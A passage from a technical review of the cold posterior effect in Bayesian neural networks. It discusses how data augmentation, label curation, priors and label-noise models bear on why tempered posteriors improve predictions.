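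The prior variance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In shorter runs at T = 1, Izmailov and colleagues tried a range of prior variances on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and every one gave better results than SGD.

Cooling did help on corrupted images, even without augmentation. On the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur and similar damage, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at T = 1 reached 70.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.0 for the ensemble. In a smaller experiment on noisy MNIST digits, lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap to SGD, but changing the prior variance did not. The best temperature depends on the test data as well as the model.

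### How augmentation changes the likelihood

At each training step, standard samplers replace every image in the batch with a randomly altered version, for example a shifted or mirrored one. They keep the label and count the result as one observation. Over many steps, the log-likelihood of an image x with label y is in effect an average over K altered copies:

(1/K) Σ_k ln p(y | x_k, w).

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that this average is not a valid log-likelihood because the resulting probabilities of the possible labels don't sum to one. The same is true of the classifier likelihoods raised to a power in the previous section.

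Suppose there are two classes and two copies of an image, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.5 for the other. The table compares four ways to combine these two probabilities.

| Method | Correct class | Other class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the copies as independent images | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average the log-likelihoods | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
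| Average the logits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

Treating the copies as independent multiplies their probabilities. The missing half of the probability is assigned to cases in which the copies have different labels, which can't occur because a person labelled only the original image and the program copied that label. This method also has no natural value for K, since an image has infinitely many slightly rotated versions and counting all of them would make the prior irrelevant.

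Averaging the log-likelihoods counts the image once, but the resulting probabilities still don't generally sum to one. Their sum depends on the weights. It equals one when the network gives the same probabilities for every copy of the image, and falls as its predictions for the copies diverge. Dividing the second row by this sum gives exactly the third row, which averages the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. Standard augmentation therefore multiplies a valid likelihood by this sum, which favours weights that are insensitive to the alterations but doesn't make the model invariant to them.

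Averaging either the logits or the probabilities over all altered versions of an image builds the invariance into the model. Nabarro and colleagues call both approaches principled and use them to test whether the invalid likelihood causes the cold posterior effect.

### Why tempering can correct for correlated copies

*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) starts from the fact that copies of an image share any error in the original, and shows the effect of this in a problem with an exact answer.

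Suppose we want to estimate an unknown mean μ from a measurement with noise variance σ². We make B copies of the measurement and add fresh noise of variance s² to each. Every copy has variance σ² + s², but any two of them have covariance σ² because they share the original error. The average of the copies therefore has variance

σ² + s²/B.

A model that treats the copies as independent assigns this average a variance of (σ² + s²)/B, which is too small. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T multiplies the assumed variance by T. The two variances agree when

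T* = (Bσ² + s²) / (σ² + s²).

With a Gaussian prior, both posteriors depend on the copies only through their average, so tempering at T* gives exactly the correct posterior. The same holds with several independent measurements.

This temperature is never below 1. With σ² = s² = 1 and ten copies, it is 5.5. The result looks like the opposite of a cold posterior, but the difference comes from how the sampler counts the data. The derivation counts all B copies of every example, while a standard sampler counts each example once, which already divides the log-likelihood by B. The equivalent temperature for the standard sampler is

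T*/B = (σ² + s²/B) / (σ² + s²),

or 0.55 in the example.

Bachmann and colleagues interpret B/T* as an effective sample size, which is about 1.8 copies here. Augmentation has still added no information about μ, since the average of the ten copies has variance 1.1, while the original measurement alone has variance 1. Cooling helps in this example because it corrects an overestimated noise level, as the likelihood assumes a noise variance of 2, part of which averages out over the copies.

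For regression with a neural network, the added noise corresponds to the change in the true function's output when augmentation alters the input. As the number of augmented copies of each input grows, the temperature a standard sampler needs approaches the correlation between the errors of two copies. If the alterations never change the true function's output, the correlation is 1 and no cooling is needed. The more they change it, the lower the correlation and the colder the posterior needs to be.

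### Networks that are less sensitive to the alterations

Bachmann and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing an ordinary ResNet-20 with one of about the same size that used group convolutions, which make a network largely insensitive to mirroring and to rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. They used the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues for the comparison.

With random crops and mirroring, both networks had similar best temperatures. Adding rotations by multiples of 90 degrees clearly lowered the ordinary network's best temperature but hardly changed the less sensitive network's. Another test removed the design feature that most disturbed the invariance and used only mirroring and 90-degree rotations. The ordinary posterior was then almost as good as the best cold one. Adding a random rotation of 10 degrees, to which the network was sensitive, brought the cold posterior effect back.

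They also compared tempering the likelihood alone with cooling the whole posterior. The best temperature was the same in both cases, which suggests that the benefit came from tempering the likelihood and that the accompanying change in prior variance mattered little.

The experiments support the direction of the prediction, but the theory does not give the best temperature for a real network. Bachmann and colleagues conjecture only that T* lies between 1 and B, which in their experiments is the number of passes through the data. For a run of 1,500 passes, like the original one on CIFAR-10, a standard sampler's best temperature could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 1.

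### Sampling with a valid likelihood

Nabarro and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using random crops and mirroring and averaging either the logits or the probabilities over eight altered copies of each image. In one version, they drew new copies throughout training, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a model that averages over all possible alterations. In the other, they fixed eight alterations before training, so they could compute the likelihood exactly.

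Without augmentation, cooling made little difference, as in the other studies. It helped with standard augmentation, and still helped in three of the four versions with a principled likelihood, including one whose likelihood was exact. The fourth version, which averaged the logits over eight fixed alterations, showed no cold posterior effect but performed much worse than the others. Averaging the probabilities over freshly altered copies at T = 0.001 gave the best result overall.

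An invalid likelihood therefore cannot be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues also question the conclusion of Izmailov and colleagues. They argue that theory gives reason to expect good results at T = 1 only when the model is right, and that a model with augmentation is probably closer to right because it predicts better. On this view, the absence of the effect without augmentation is the artefact. The two groups agree that the effect disappears without augmentation, but they disagree about which model a theory of cold posteriors should explain. Better predictions don't make a model correct, however, so a model with a principled likelihood may still have the wrong noise level or an unsuitable prior.

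Bachmann and colleagues object that averaging treats the altered copies as hidden causes of the original image, although a program makes the copies from the original. They attribute the remaining cold posterior effect to this choice. They propose a different model of augmentation, but they did not sample from a network posterior that explicitly includes the correlations, so nobody yet knows whether T = 1 would be best for that posterior.

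### Producing the effect from one cause at a time

Noci and colleagues tested whether curation, augmentation and the prior could each produce a cold posterior effect alone. They used the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, mainly with a ResNet-20 and a Gaussian prior of variance 1, at six temperatures from 0.001 to 1. They measured the effect by dividing the test NLL at the best temperature by the test NLL at T = 1, so a lower ratio means a stronger effect. Without augmentation, they found no effect on the full CIFAR-10 dataset or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

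Dataset builders often curate images by keeping only those whose label several people agree on, and Aitchison proposed that this makes cold posteriors work better. To control the amount of curation, Noci and colleagues trained a network on part of a dataset and used its predicted probabilities to draw several labels for each remaining image. They kept an image only if all its labels agreed. Curating only the training set produced no cold posterior effect, however many labels they drew per image, but curating the test set as well did. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are themselves curated, yet neither showed the effect without augmentation, so their curation was apparently too weak to cause it alone.

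**Augmentation.** Switching on augmentation produced a clear effect on both datasets.

One experiment increased the prior's influence by reducing the number of labels, since the log-likelihood is a sum over labels and the log-prior is not. It used random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 SVHN images, without augmentation, and the same number of gradient steps for each subset. The cold posterior effect appeared and grew stronger as the subsets became smaller.

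A ResNet-20 has between about 8 and 66 weights per label on these subsets, so the benefit of a larger multiplier increased with D/N, as it does for the ELBO. But the ratio alone cannot explain this, because accurate sampling showed no effect on the IMDB reviews, where there were 130 weights per label.

Noci and colleagues see the subset results as a strong indication that the prior is at fault. But the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the prior from that of the likelihood. For instance, if the likelihood assumes too much label noise, the posterior gives too little weight to the data, which can also matter more when labels are scarce.

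The ordinary posterior can do better than SGD and still do worse than a cold posterior, so these results are compatible with those of Wenzel and colleagues. They found that with fewer labels the ResNet-20 posterior at T = 1 held up better than SGD, but they compared it with a single SGD network, which overfits a small dataset badly. Noci and colleagues compared T = 1 with averages over networks at lower temperatures.

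Noci and colleagues also found that the cold posterior effect was stronger with fewer labelled points in a simple two-dimensional problem. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters, for which the best boundary between the classes is a straight line, and trained a network with one hidden layer. With 32 points, the boundary at T = 0.01 was simpler than at T = 1. This suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much weight to complicated functions. But cooling also narrows the prior, which might have simplified the boundary without any change to the likelihood.

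### Priors with heavy tails or correlations

If an unsuitable prior contributes to the effect, a better one should reduce it. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tried heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, and priors that correlate neighbouring weights in convolutional filters.

According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, these priors could also remove the effect, but they improved performance less. Correlated priors improved convolutional networks without reducing the effect. Nabarro and colleagues report that correlated priors strengthened the effect in a ResNet on CIFAR-10. A prior can therefore improve predictions at every temperature and also increase the benefit of lowering the temperature.

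*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* reports that neither kind of prior removes the cold posterior effect in convolutional networks trained with augmentation. This is compatible with the favourable results for heavy-tailed priors if those results came from networks trained without augmentation, where cooling has less to correct in the likelihood.

Using accurate sampling, Izmailov and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between priors on the IMDB reviews. Accuracy was 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9 with a logistic prior, which has somewhat heavier tails. All these runs used T = 1, so they don't show whether the choice of prior changes the best temperature.

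### Gaussian priors and redundant weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling also showed that most individual weights have nearly the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior. A mean-field q close to the prior ignores the data, but the exact posterior still predicts well. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) explains why, assuming an isotropic Gaussian prior.

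Their simplest example is a linear network with one input and M hidden units:

f(x) = Σ_m a_m b_m x.

Every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Suppose the data require the sum of the products a_m b_m to equal β. Changing the signs of both weights in a unit leaves f unchanged, so the posterior mean of every weight is zero. As the number of units M grows, the variance of each weight approaches τ². The data then affect a single unit only through a covariance of β/M between its two weights, which also shrinks to zero. The M covariances still add up to β, so the network fits the data even though each weight's posterior distribution is close to its prior.

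A mean-field q sets all these covariances to zero. To give the sum a mean of β, it must move the means of the weights, which adds at least |β|/τ² nats to the KL term. If the variances of the weights stay at τ², the sum also has a variance of at least Mτ⁴. The exact posterior avoids this variance because the products depend on one another so that their sum stays at β. A mean-field q can reduce the variance only by narrowing the distributions of many weights, and each one it narrows increases the KL term.

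In ReLU networks, one useful unit can split into several copies that together produce the same output. Kobialka and colleagues show that near the solutions with the smallest squared weights, the Gaussian prior tends to spread this output across the copies. Each weight's mean then shrinks as 1/√M and the covariances shrink as 1/M². For deeper networks they use a local Gaussian approximation, in which the posterior variance equals the prior variance along any direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged, as in the random-feature regression.

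Tests of these ideas used up to ten million draws from 10,000 separate runs. The weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, but many pairs of weights were clearly correlated, and there was no sign that the networks ignored the data. Sampling gave a lower prediction error than mean-field variational inference on each of four regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet of 76,106 weights, sampling reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.3 per cent for the mean-field method. Part of this gap may come from noisy gradients in the variational training.

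Kobialka and colleagues call a network "overparametrised" if it has more hidden units than the task needs. The networks in their regression comparison had about 700 weights and were trained on roughly 540 to 12,200 labels, and their ResNet had only 1.5 weights per label. Kobialka and colleagues also did not vary the temperature. Their results explain how a posterior can resemble the prior weight by weight and still fit the data, but don't test whether an isotropic Gaussian prior causes the cold posterior effect when D is much larger than N.

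## Labels that are cleaner than the likelihood assumes

A regression model has a noise variance that lets its user state how reliable the labels are, but a classifier has no such setting. If a network gives a picture a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat, the standard likelihood treats the label "cat" as one random draw with that probability, however carefully people checked it. Several researchers have argued that this misrepresents benchmark datasets, whose labels are mostly correct, and that a likelihood multiplier above 1 corrects this. Aitchison attributes the mistake to the way people select images, and Adlam and colleagues to the prior. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, base their argument on how weakly a single label constrains the class probabilities.

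### Images that every annotator agrees on

Builders of image benchmarks leave out doubtful pictures. CIFAR-10's labellers were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. ImageNet included a picture only after several paid annotators agreed on it.

Aitchison turns this practice into a simple model. Draw a random image x and ask S annotators to label it independently. Each chooses class y with probability p_y(x, w), the output of a network with weights w. The image enters the dataset only if all S choose the same class. The probability that they all choose y is

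P(all S choose y | x, w) = p_y(x, w)^S.

The probability of drawing x does not depend on the weights, so for the images in the dataset Bayes' rule gives

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × the product of p_y(x, w)^S over all retained images.

This is a tempered posterior with κ = S.

If three annotators (S = 3) independently label an image "cat" with probability 0.7 or "dog" with probability 0.3, all three say "cat" with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and "dog" with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The probability that they disagree is the remaining 0.63. Wenzel and colleagues had objected that the powers of a classifier's probabilities do not sum to one, and had rejected adding an extra class to absorb the difference because it could never occur. In Aitchison's model, the extra class is disagreement, which does occur, but the images that annotators disagree on are left out of the dataset.

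Dividing by the probability of agreement would give "cat" a probability of 0.343/0.37, or 0.93. Aitchison rejects this for training because agreement is itself evidence about the weights. If three people agree on an image, its class probabilities are probably close to 0 or 1, so the image is probably not near the boundary between classes.

### What the discarded images would add

The derivation is exact only if the posterior also includes the discarded images. Each contributes a factor of 1 − Σ_y p_y(x, w)^S, which is 0.63 in the example. These factors favour weights that leave some images ambiguous, since a network that was certain about every image would assign zero probability to any disagreement between labels. If the discarded images are lost, computing their contribution requires averaging over the distribution the images were drawn from, which is unknown. Standard cold posteriors omit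 this contribution.

The test images usually pass through the same filter, which causes another mismatch. In the example, a retained test image has the label "cat" with probability 0.93, but the network's ordinary prediction is 0.7. The expected log loss is then 0.42 nats, compared with 0.26 for a prediction of 0.93. Cooling can therefore improve the test score by making predictions more confident, even if 0.7 is the correct probability that a single annotator chooses "cat".

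Aitchison simulated the process with a Gaussian process classifier and 50 inputs on a line, where the number of annotators is known.

| Training | Testing | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct likelihood, discarded inputs included | The same | 1 |
| Ordinary likelihood, retained inputs only, S = 4 | Correct likelihood, discarded inputs included | about 1 |
| Ordinary likelihood, retained inputs only | The same | roughly 1/S |

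The last two rows use the same kind of training, so the benefit of cooling depends on how one chooses and scores the test data.

A small neural network with 30 hidden units, trained on 100 examples, behaved much like the Gaussian process. Aitchison averaged the results over 500 simulated datasets. The best temperature was 1 for a single annotator and fell to somewhat below 1/S as S increased. The network had at least 210 weights, about twice the number of labels, yet it needed no multiplier when S was 1.

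### Galaxies, repeated labels and wrong labels

Galaxy Zoo 2 allows a test on real images because about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy, and the dataset includes galaxies whether or not the volunteers agreed. Aitchison trained one ResNet-18 on 2,500 randomly chosen galaxies and another on 2,500 galaxies with high agreement, testing each on 10,000 galaxies of the same kind. Lowering the temperature changed the NLL and the error rate by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones.

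Both networks had about 4,400 weights per label, so D/N cannot explain the difference. The remaining effect on uncurated galaxies may come from augmentation, since both runs used random rotations. Galaxies with high agreement are also easier to classify, so curation changed the difficulty of the task, which weakens the comparison.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal with the single original labels, but the benefit almost disappeared with all the CIFAR-10H labels.

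The theory predicts this result, but 50 labels also make the log-likelihood about 50 times as strong, so the same result would appear if a stronger likelihood helped for any other reason. Aitchison accepts the similarity and replies that Bayesian inference requires using all the labels one has. That justifies a multiplier of about 50 when 50 people labelled each image. For a dataset with one recorded label per image, the number of annotators remains a guess. Aitchison suggests that the effective S may exceed 10, because everyone agreed on almost half of the images in CIFAR-10H.

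Aitchison also added noise to the CIFAR-10 labels. The cold posterior effect shrank as the noise increased and eventually reversed. The effect therefore depends on how reliable the labels are, and Aitchison takes this as evidence that an unsuitable prior is not the main cause. The effect was also strong when Aitchison trained a single weight vector, so it requires neither a sampler nor a restricted q.

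Curation is not always enough, however, since cooling made predictions worse in Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs without augmentation.

### The noise that a prior implies

Adlam and colleagues study infinitely wide networks, whose prior is a Gaussian process, and ask how likely a second annotator would be to contradict the first. In a two-class example where each raw output has a prior variance of 1,000, the model gives a 2 per cent chance that two labels for the same image differ. At T = 0.01 the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. With an output variance of 1, the chance at T = 1 is about 36 per cent, far more disagreement than one would expect for handwritten digits.

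They also sampled the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and NLL. D/N is infinite for this model, so it can't be used as a multiplier.

To test the effect of assuming the wrong noise level, Adlam and colleagues generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them by Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel. The best temperature was 1 when the model assumed the correct noise, below 1 when it assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. Cooling a Gaussian process regression changes the variance of its predictions but not their mean, so the experiment explains why cooling improves uncertainty estimates but not why it makes classifiers more accurate.

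Larger weights give more confident predictions, so Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested whether a wider prior on the weights could correct for a prior that implies too much noise. They used a ResNet-20 on augmented CIFAR-10. Widening the prior made networks drawn from it more confident, but the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence on the training images at every prior width. A cold posterior could reach 99 per cent confidence even when draws from the prior were close to uniform guessing.

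### How much one label tells a classifier

Kapoor and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities, to describe the same problem. For C classes with probabilities f_1 to f_C, its density is proportional to the product of f_c^(a_c − 1) over all classes. Setting every a_c to 1 makes all lists equally likely, and increasing one a_c favours lists that give class c a higher probability.

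Suppose that all lists are equally likely before an image has a label. Observing class y multiplies the density by f_y, which raises a_y from 1 to 2. The expected probability of the observed class is then only 2/(C + 1). Multiplying the log-likelihood by κ raises a_y to 1 + κ instead, and the expected probability becomes

(1 + κ) / (C + κ).

| Multiplier κ | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 100 classes |
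|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 92% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

The calculation treats every image separately. A real network also learns about an image from the labels of similar images, so its confidence can be much higher or lower than in the table, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

An apparently simpler way to sharpen the likelihood is to multiply the network's raw outputs by κ and normalise the resulting probabilities. This gives a valid likelihood, with the same formula that gave 0.93 in the annotator example. It did not remove the cold posterior effect in a ResNet-18, because it amounts to little more than changing the prior scale of the last layer. A coin that has landed heads once illustrates the limitation. Under a uniform prior, the expected probability of heads cannot exceed 0.75 with the normalised likelihood, however large κ is, but it approaches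 1 with the tempered likelihood as κ grows.

### The noisy Dirichlet model

Instead of increasing a_y, one can reduce the starting value of every a_c from 1 to a small number α. The observed class then has a value of α + 1 and the others have α. For 100 classes, α = 0.01 gives an expected confidence of 50.5 per cent, the same as κ = 100. In terms of the weights, the posterior is proportional to

p(w) × the product over training images of [f_1^(α−1) × … × f_C^(α−1)] × f_y.

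The last factor is the ordinary likelihood of one label. The factors in brackets depend on the training images but not on their labels, so Kapoor and colleagues treat them as part of the prior. With α below 1, they favour class probabilities close to zero, which usually means confident predictions. They apply only at the training images, so the network can remain uncertain elsewhere.

The construction comes from Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, who wanted a faster way to fit Gaussian process classifiers. They replace each label with a numerical target for every raw output, so that classification becomes regression. For a class with Dirichlet value a, the target has

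variance s² = ln(1 + 1/a) and mean ln a − s²/2.

At α = 0.01, the target for the observed class is 6.6 above the others, which corresponds to odds of about 720 to 1. At α = 10⁻⁶, the gap is 20.4, or odds of about 700 million to 1. Kapoor and colleagues used this Gaussian version in all their experiments because it was more numerically stable.

### Results with noisy labels and augmentation

On CIFAR-10, the noisy Dirichlet model with α = 10⁻⁶ had nearly the same accuracy at every temperature, so it removed the cold posterior effect as measured by accuracy. *Appendix for On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* gives results for a ResNet-18 with different shares of noisy training labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the best setting in brackets.

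| Noisy labels | Ordinary, T = 1 | Best tempered | Best noisy Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 93.3 (T = 0.001) | 92.8 (α = 0.0001) |
| 10% | 83.1 | 89.7 (T = 0.1) | 90.3 (α = 0.001) |
| 20% | 80.6 | 88.5 (T = 0.1) | 88.7 (α = 0.01) |
| 50% | 68.7 | 81.9 (T = 0.1) | 82.6 (α = 0.01) |
| 80% | 41.2 | 59.9 (T = 0.1) | 60.6 (α = 0.01) |

The best temperature rose once labels became noisy, as the explanation predicts. But T = 0.1 still beat T = 1 by nearly 19 points when 80 per cent of the labels were noisy, so clean labels cannot explain a multiplier of 10 there. In Aitchison's experiment, noise eventually reversed the effect, so the outcome probably also depends on other details of training.

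The noisy Dirichlet model can also have a high NLL despite high accuracy. With clean labels and α = 10⁻⁶, it reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, but its NLL per image, averaged over individual sampled networks, was 0.81, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary posterior and 0.35 for the best tempered one. Increasing α to 0.01 lowered the NLL to 0.36 and the accuracy to 91.5 per cent. With 20 per cent noisy labels, however, the model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 2.4 per cent, against 14.4 for tempering and 17.9 for the ordinary posterior.

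Kapoor and colleagues found that augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images for both the tempered and the noisy Dirichlet models, across the temperatures and values of α they tried. A lower temperature or a smaller α compensated for this. The best temperature for test NLL was 1 when augmentation only flipped the images, between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, and at most 0.0001 with AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration. T = 1 was best with flips even though the labels were equally clean in every case, which suggests that clean labels alone do not require a large multiplier on the likelihood.

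Marek and colleagues found that the exact noisy Dirichlet prior is not a valid distribution over weights. It grows without limit as a class probability approaches zero, and a network can keep raising it by increasing a single constant in its last layer, so training diverges. The Gaussian version avoids this, but it changes the likelihood as well as the prior. When they tested the two changes separately, neither matched the accuracy of a cold posterior.

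They then capped how much the prior can favour small probabilities, so that the prior is valid when combined with a Gaussian prior on the weights. With augmentation and the ordinary likelihood at T = 1, this "DirClip" prior raised a ResNet-20's test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 per cent, close to the cold posterior's. The strongest versions worked only when sampling started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. They also needed about 200 sampled networks to reach an NLL that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

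### Is a tempered posterior Bayesian?

Kapoor and colleagues answer the objection that tempering departs from Bayes' rule by interpreting κ as the number of labels observed for each image. A model in which each image has κ identical labels is valid. But the dataset usually records one label per image, so this interpretation is literally true only if κ people labelled each image and agreed. Kapoor and colleagues add that a model can reasonably include a class absent from the training data, and Aitchison's disagreement outcome gives that class a concrete meaning.

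Marek and colleagues provide a better defence, which does not require any extra labels. For each training image, their "confidence prior" multiplies the prior by the network's highest class probability raised to the power κ − 1. If the labelled class is also the most probable one, multiplying by the ordinary likelihood gives

f_y^(κ−1) × f_y = f_y^κ,

exactly the tempered likelihood. With κ = 3 and a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the result for the label "cat" is again 0.343. For the label "dog", the confidence prior gives 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, while tempering gives 0.027. The two posteriors therefore agree, up to a constant, for all weights that classify every training image correctly, but tempering penalises misclassified images more heavily.

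A researcher can believe, before seeing any labels, that each training image clearly belongs to one class. Tempering approximates ordinary Bayesian inference under that belief. It is also much easier to use than the confidence prior, which makes samplers get stuck because it favours confident predictions even when the class is wrong. This defence allows κ to exceed 1 but doesn't determine how large it should be.

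### Clean labels and the size of the multiplier

For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 1,000 labels, Harvey and colleagues set κ = D/N = 23,500. Under the curation model, this would require 23,500 unanimous annotators per image. At least half of the images would be kept only if each annotator's probability of dissenting were no more than about 3 in 100,000. In CIFAR-10H, more than half of the images had at least one dissent among 50 annotators.

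The Dirichlet calculation allows larger multipliers if a researcher is very confident in the labels. With ten classes, κ = 23,500 corresponds to an expected error of about 0.04 per cent. But Harvey and colleagues' rule gives κ = 470 for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, an expected error of 1.9 per cent, and κ = 235,000 for a subset of 100, an expected error of 0.004 per cent. Labels do not become 500 times more reliable when fewer images are drawn, and their reliability does not depend on the size of the network. Label noise therefore does not explain why κ should depend on D or grow as N shrinks.

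Modelling the label noise correctly would not cure the ELBO's underfitting either. In the random-features regression, the best isotropic q stayed close to the prior even with the true noise variance. If fifty annotators agreed on the label of each of 1,000 images, the ceiling on the KL term would rise from 2,303 to about 115,000 nats, but giving every weight of a ResNet-50 a standard deviation of 0.1 under a unit prior requires a KL of more than 42 million nats.

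Multipliers between 10 and 100, which often worked best in the sampling experiments, are easier to justify when the labels have been carefully checked. Even then, Aitchison warns that needing very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the prior or the inference method.

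## Underfitting as a condition for the cold posterior effect, and the choice of temperature

A restricted q, a likelihood that assumes too much label noise and an unsuitable prior can each make a likelihood multiplier above 1 improve predictions. In *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a condition that covers all such cases, and proved that the cold posterior effect can occur only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Their argument concerns tempered posteriors, in which κ multiplies the log-likelihood and the prior is unchanged. The full argument is also a chapter of Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024).

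### Two losses and one multiplier

The training loss here is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training labels, averaged over weights drawn from the posterior. The test loss is the NLL of the averaged prediction on new data. A posterior underfits here if some other distribution over the weights has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss. The cold posterior effect is present if raising κ slightly above 1 lowers the test loss.

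The proof starts from the way averages over a tempered posterior change with κ. For any function f of the weights that does not itself depend on κ,

d/dκ E[f(w)] = Cov(ln p(y | w), f(w)),

where the average and the covariance are over the tempered posterior. Setting f to −ln p(y | w) gives

d/dκ (training loss) = −Var(ln p(y | w)).

The variance is zero only if the data have no influence on the posterior, so in practice raising κ always lowers the training loss. If raising κ also lowers the test loss, the ordinary posterior underfits, because the tempered posterior has both lower training loss and lower test loss.

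In the example from the first section, with one weight and one measurement of 1, whether the posterior underfits depends on the test loss. Raising κ from 1 to 2 lowers the training loss from 0.375 to 0.222 nats, leaving out a constant. If the true weight is 1, the test loss also falls, from 1.54 to 1.48 nats, so the posterior at κ = 1 underfits. If the true weight is 0, the test loss rises from 1.54 to 1.60 nats, and a κ smaller than 1 would lower it.

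Much of the theorem therefore follows from the definition. The training loss falls with κ in every model, so saying that the posterior underfits adds little to the observation that the test loss falls too. The training loss also falls with κ for the best q in any restricted family with a fixed prior, because a larger κ reduces the relative weight of the KL term, and the KL term of the best q grows only if the fit improves. A posterior that classifies nearly every training image correctly can still underfit in the theorem's sense, which is much milder than the collapse to uniform guessing under the ordinary ELBO.

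Another, more informative result from Zhang and colleagues concerns updating the ordinary posterior on one new example and averaging the outcome over all the examples we might have drawn. The slope of the test loss at κ = 1 equals the resulting change in the training loss on the original data. The cold posterior effect is thus present exactly when one more example would, on average, improve the fit to the examples already seen. Both results describe only small changes around κ = 1, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the test loss could still rise at first and then fall at a much larger κ.

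### Changing the prior, the likelihood and the network

To separate the cold posterior effect from sampling errors, Zhang and colleagues used linear regression with more weights than examples, where the posterior has an exact formula. A likelihood that assumed too much noise produced the effect, though it was far weaker with 50 examples than with five. An unsuitable prior also produced it. When the likelihood assumed too little noise, κ below 1 gave better predictions instead.

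They also sampled the weights of convolutional networks on MNIST. A small network with a very narrow prior (scale 0.0005) had a high training loss and a strong cold posterior effect. Widening the prior to a scale of 1 greatly weakened the effect. Keeping the narrow prior but doubling the network's raw outputs, which sharpens the likelihood, also weakened it. They reported similar results for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

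The effect was much weaker in a larger network than in the small one. Wenzel and colleagues had found the reverse, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's cooling of the prior, which need not lower the training loss. Another possible reason is that the prior variance in those experiments was fixed, which made wider networks vary more under the prior. The weaker effect in the larger network is also the opposite of what the rule κ = D/N would suggest. A large network can fit more labels, but a q that stays near the prior does not use this ability. Increasing a network's size can therefore reduce underfitting with a sampler and increase it with the ordinary ELBO.

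The covariance formula also offers an explanation for the role of data augmentation. When f is the test loss of a single network, the formula shows that the posterior average of this loss falls fastest with κ if networks that fit the training data well also tend to do well on new data. Useful augmentation can strengthen this link. On MNIST, ordinary augmentation produced a cold posterior effect on the average loss of single networks. When Zhang and colleagues instead scrambled the pixels of the training images with one fixed permutation, raising κ increased that loss.

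### An ordinary posterior with a different prior

Zhang and colleagues also defend tempering against the charge that it abandons Bayes' rule. Extending a result by Zeno and colleagues for classification, they split the tempered likelihood of each label into two factors. Let Z(x, w) be the sum of p(y′ | x, w)^κ over all possible labels y′, or the integral in regression. The new likelihood is

p(y | x, w)^κ / Z(x, w),

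and the new prior is proportional to

p(w) × the product of Z(x, w) over all training inputs.

Multiplying the two cancels Z and gives back the tempered posterior. The new likelihood sums to one, so for fixed κ the tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior.

At κ = 3, the factor Z in the new prior is 0.37 for a network that gives the earlier image probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". For a network that gives 0.99 and 0.01, Z is 0.97, whichever class gets the 0.99. The new prior therefore favours the more confident network by a factor of 2.6 for this one image, whether or not its prediction is correct. Over a thousand such images, the ratio exceeds 10⁴¹⁸.

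Such a prior depends on the training images. Bayes' rule permits this because a classifier predicts labels from inputs, so the prior can be conditioned on those inputs. But nobody can write the prior down before collecting the images, and adding another image changes it. It also encodes a belief that the training images are unambiguous, but no such belief about test images from the same source. Regression with a fixed noise variance avoids this problem because Z does not depend on the weights, so the prior is unchanged.

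Someone who accepts the new likelihood should also predict with its sharper probabilities, but standard practice is to sample from the tempered posterior and then predict with the original probabilities.

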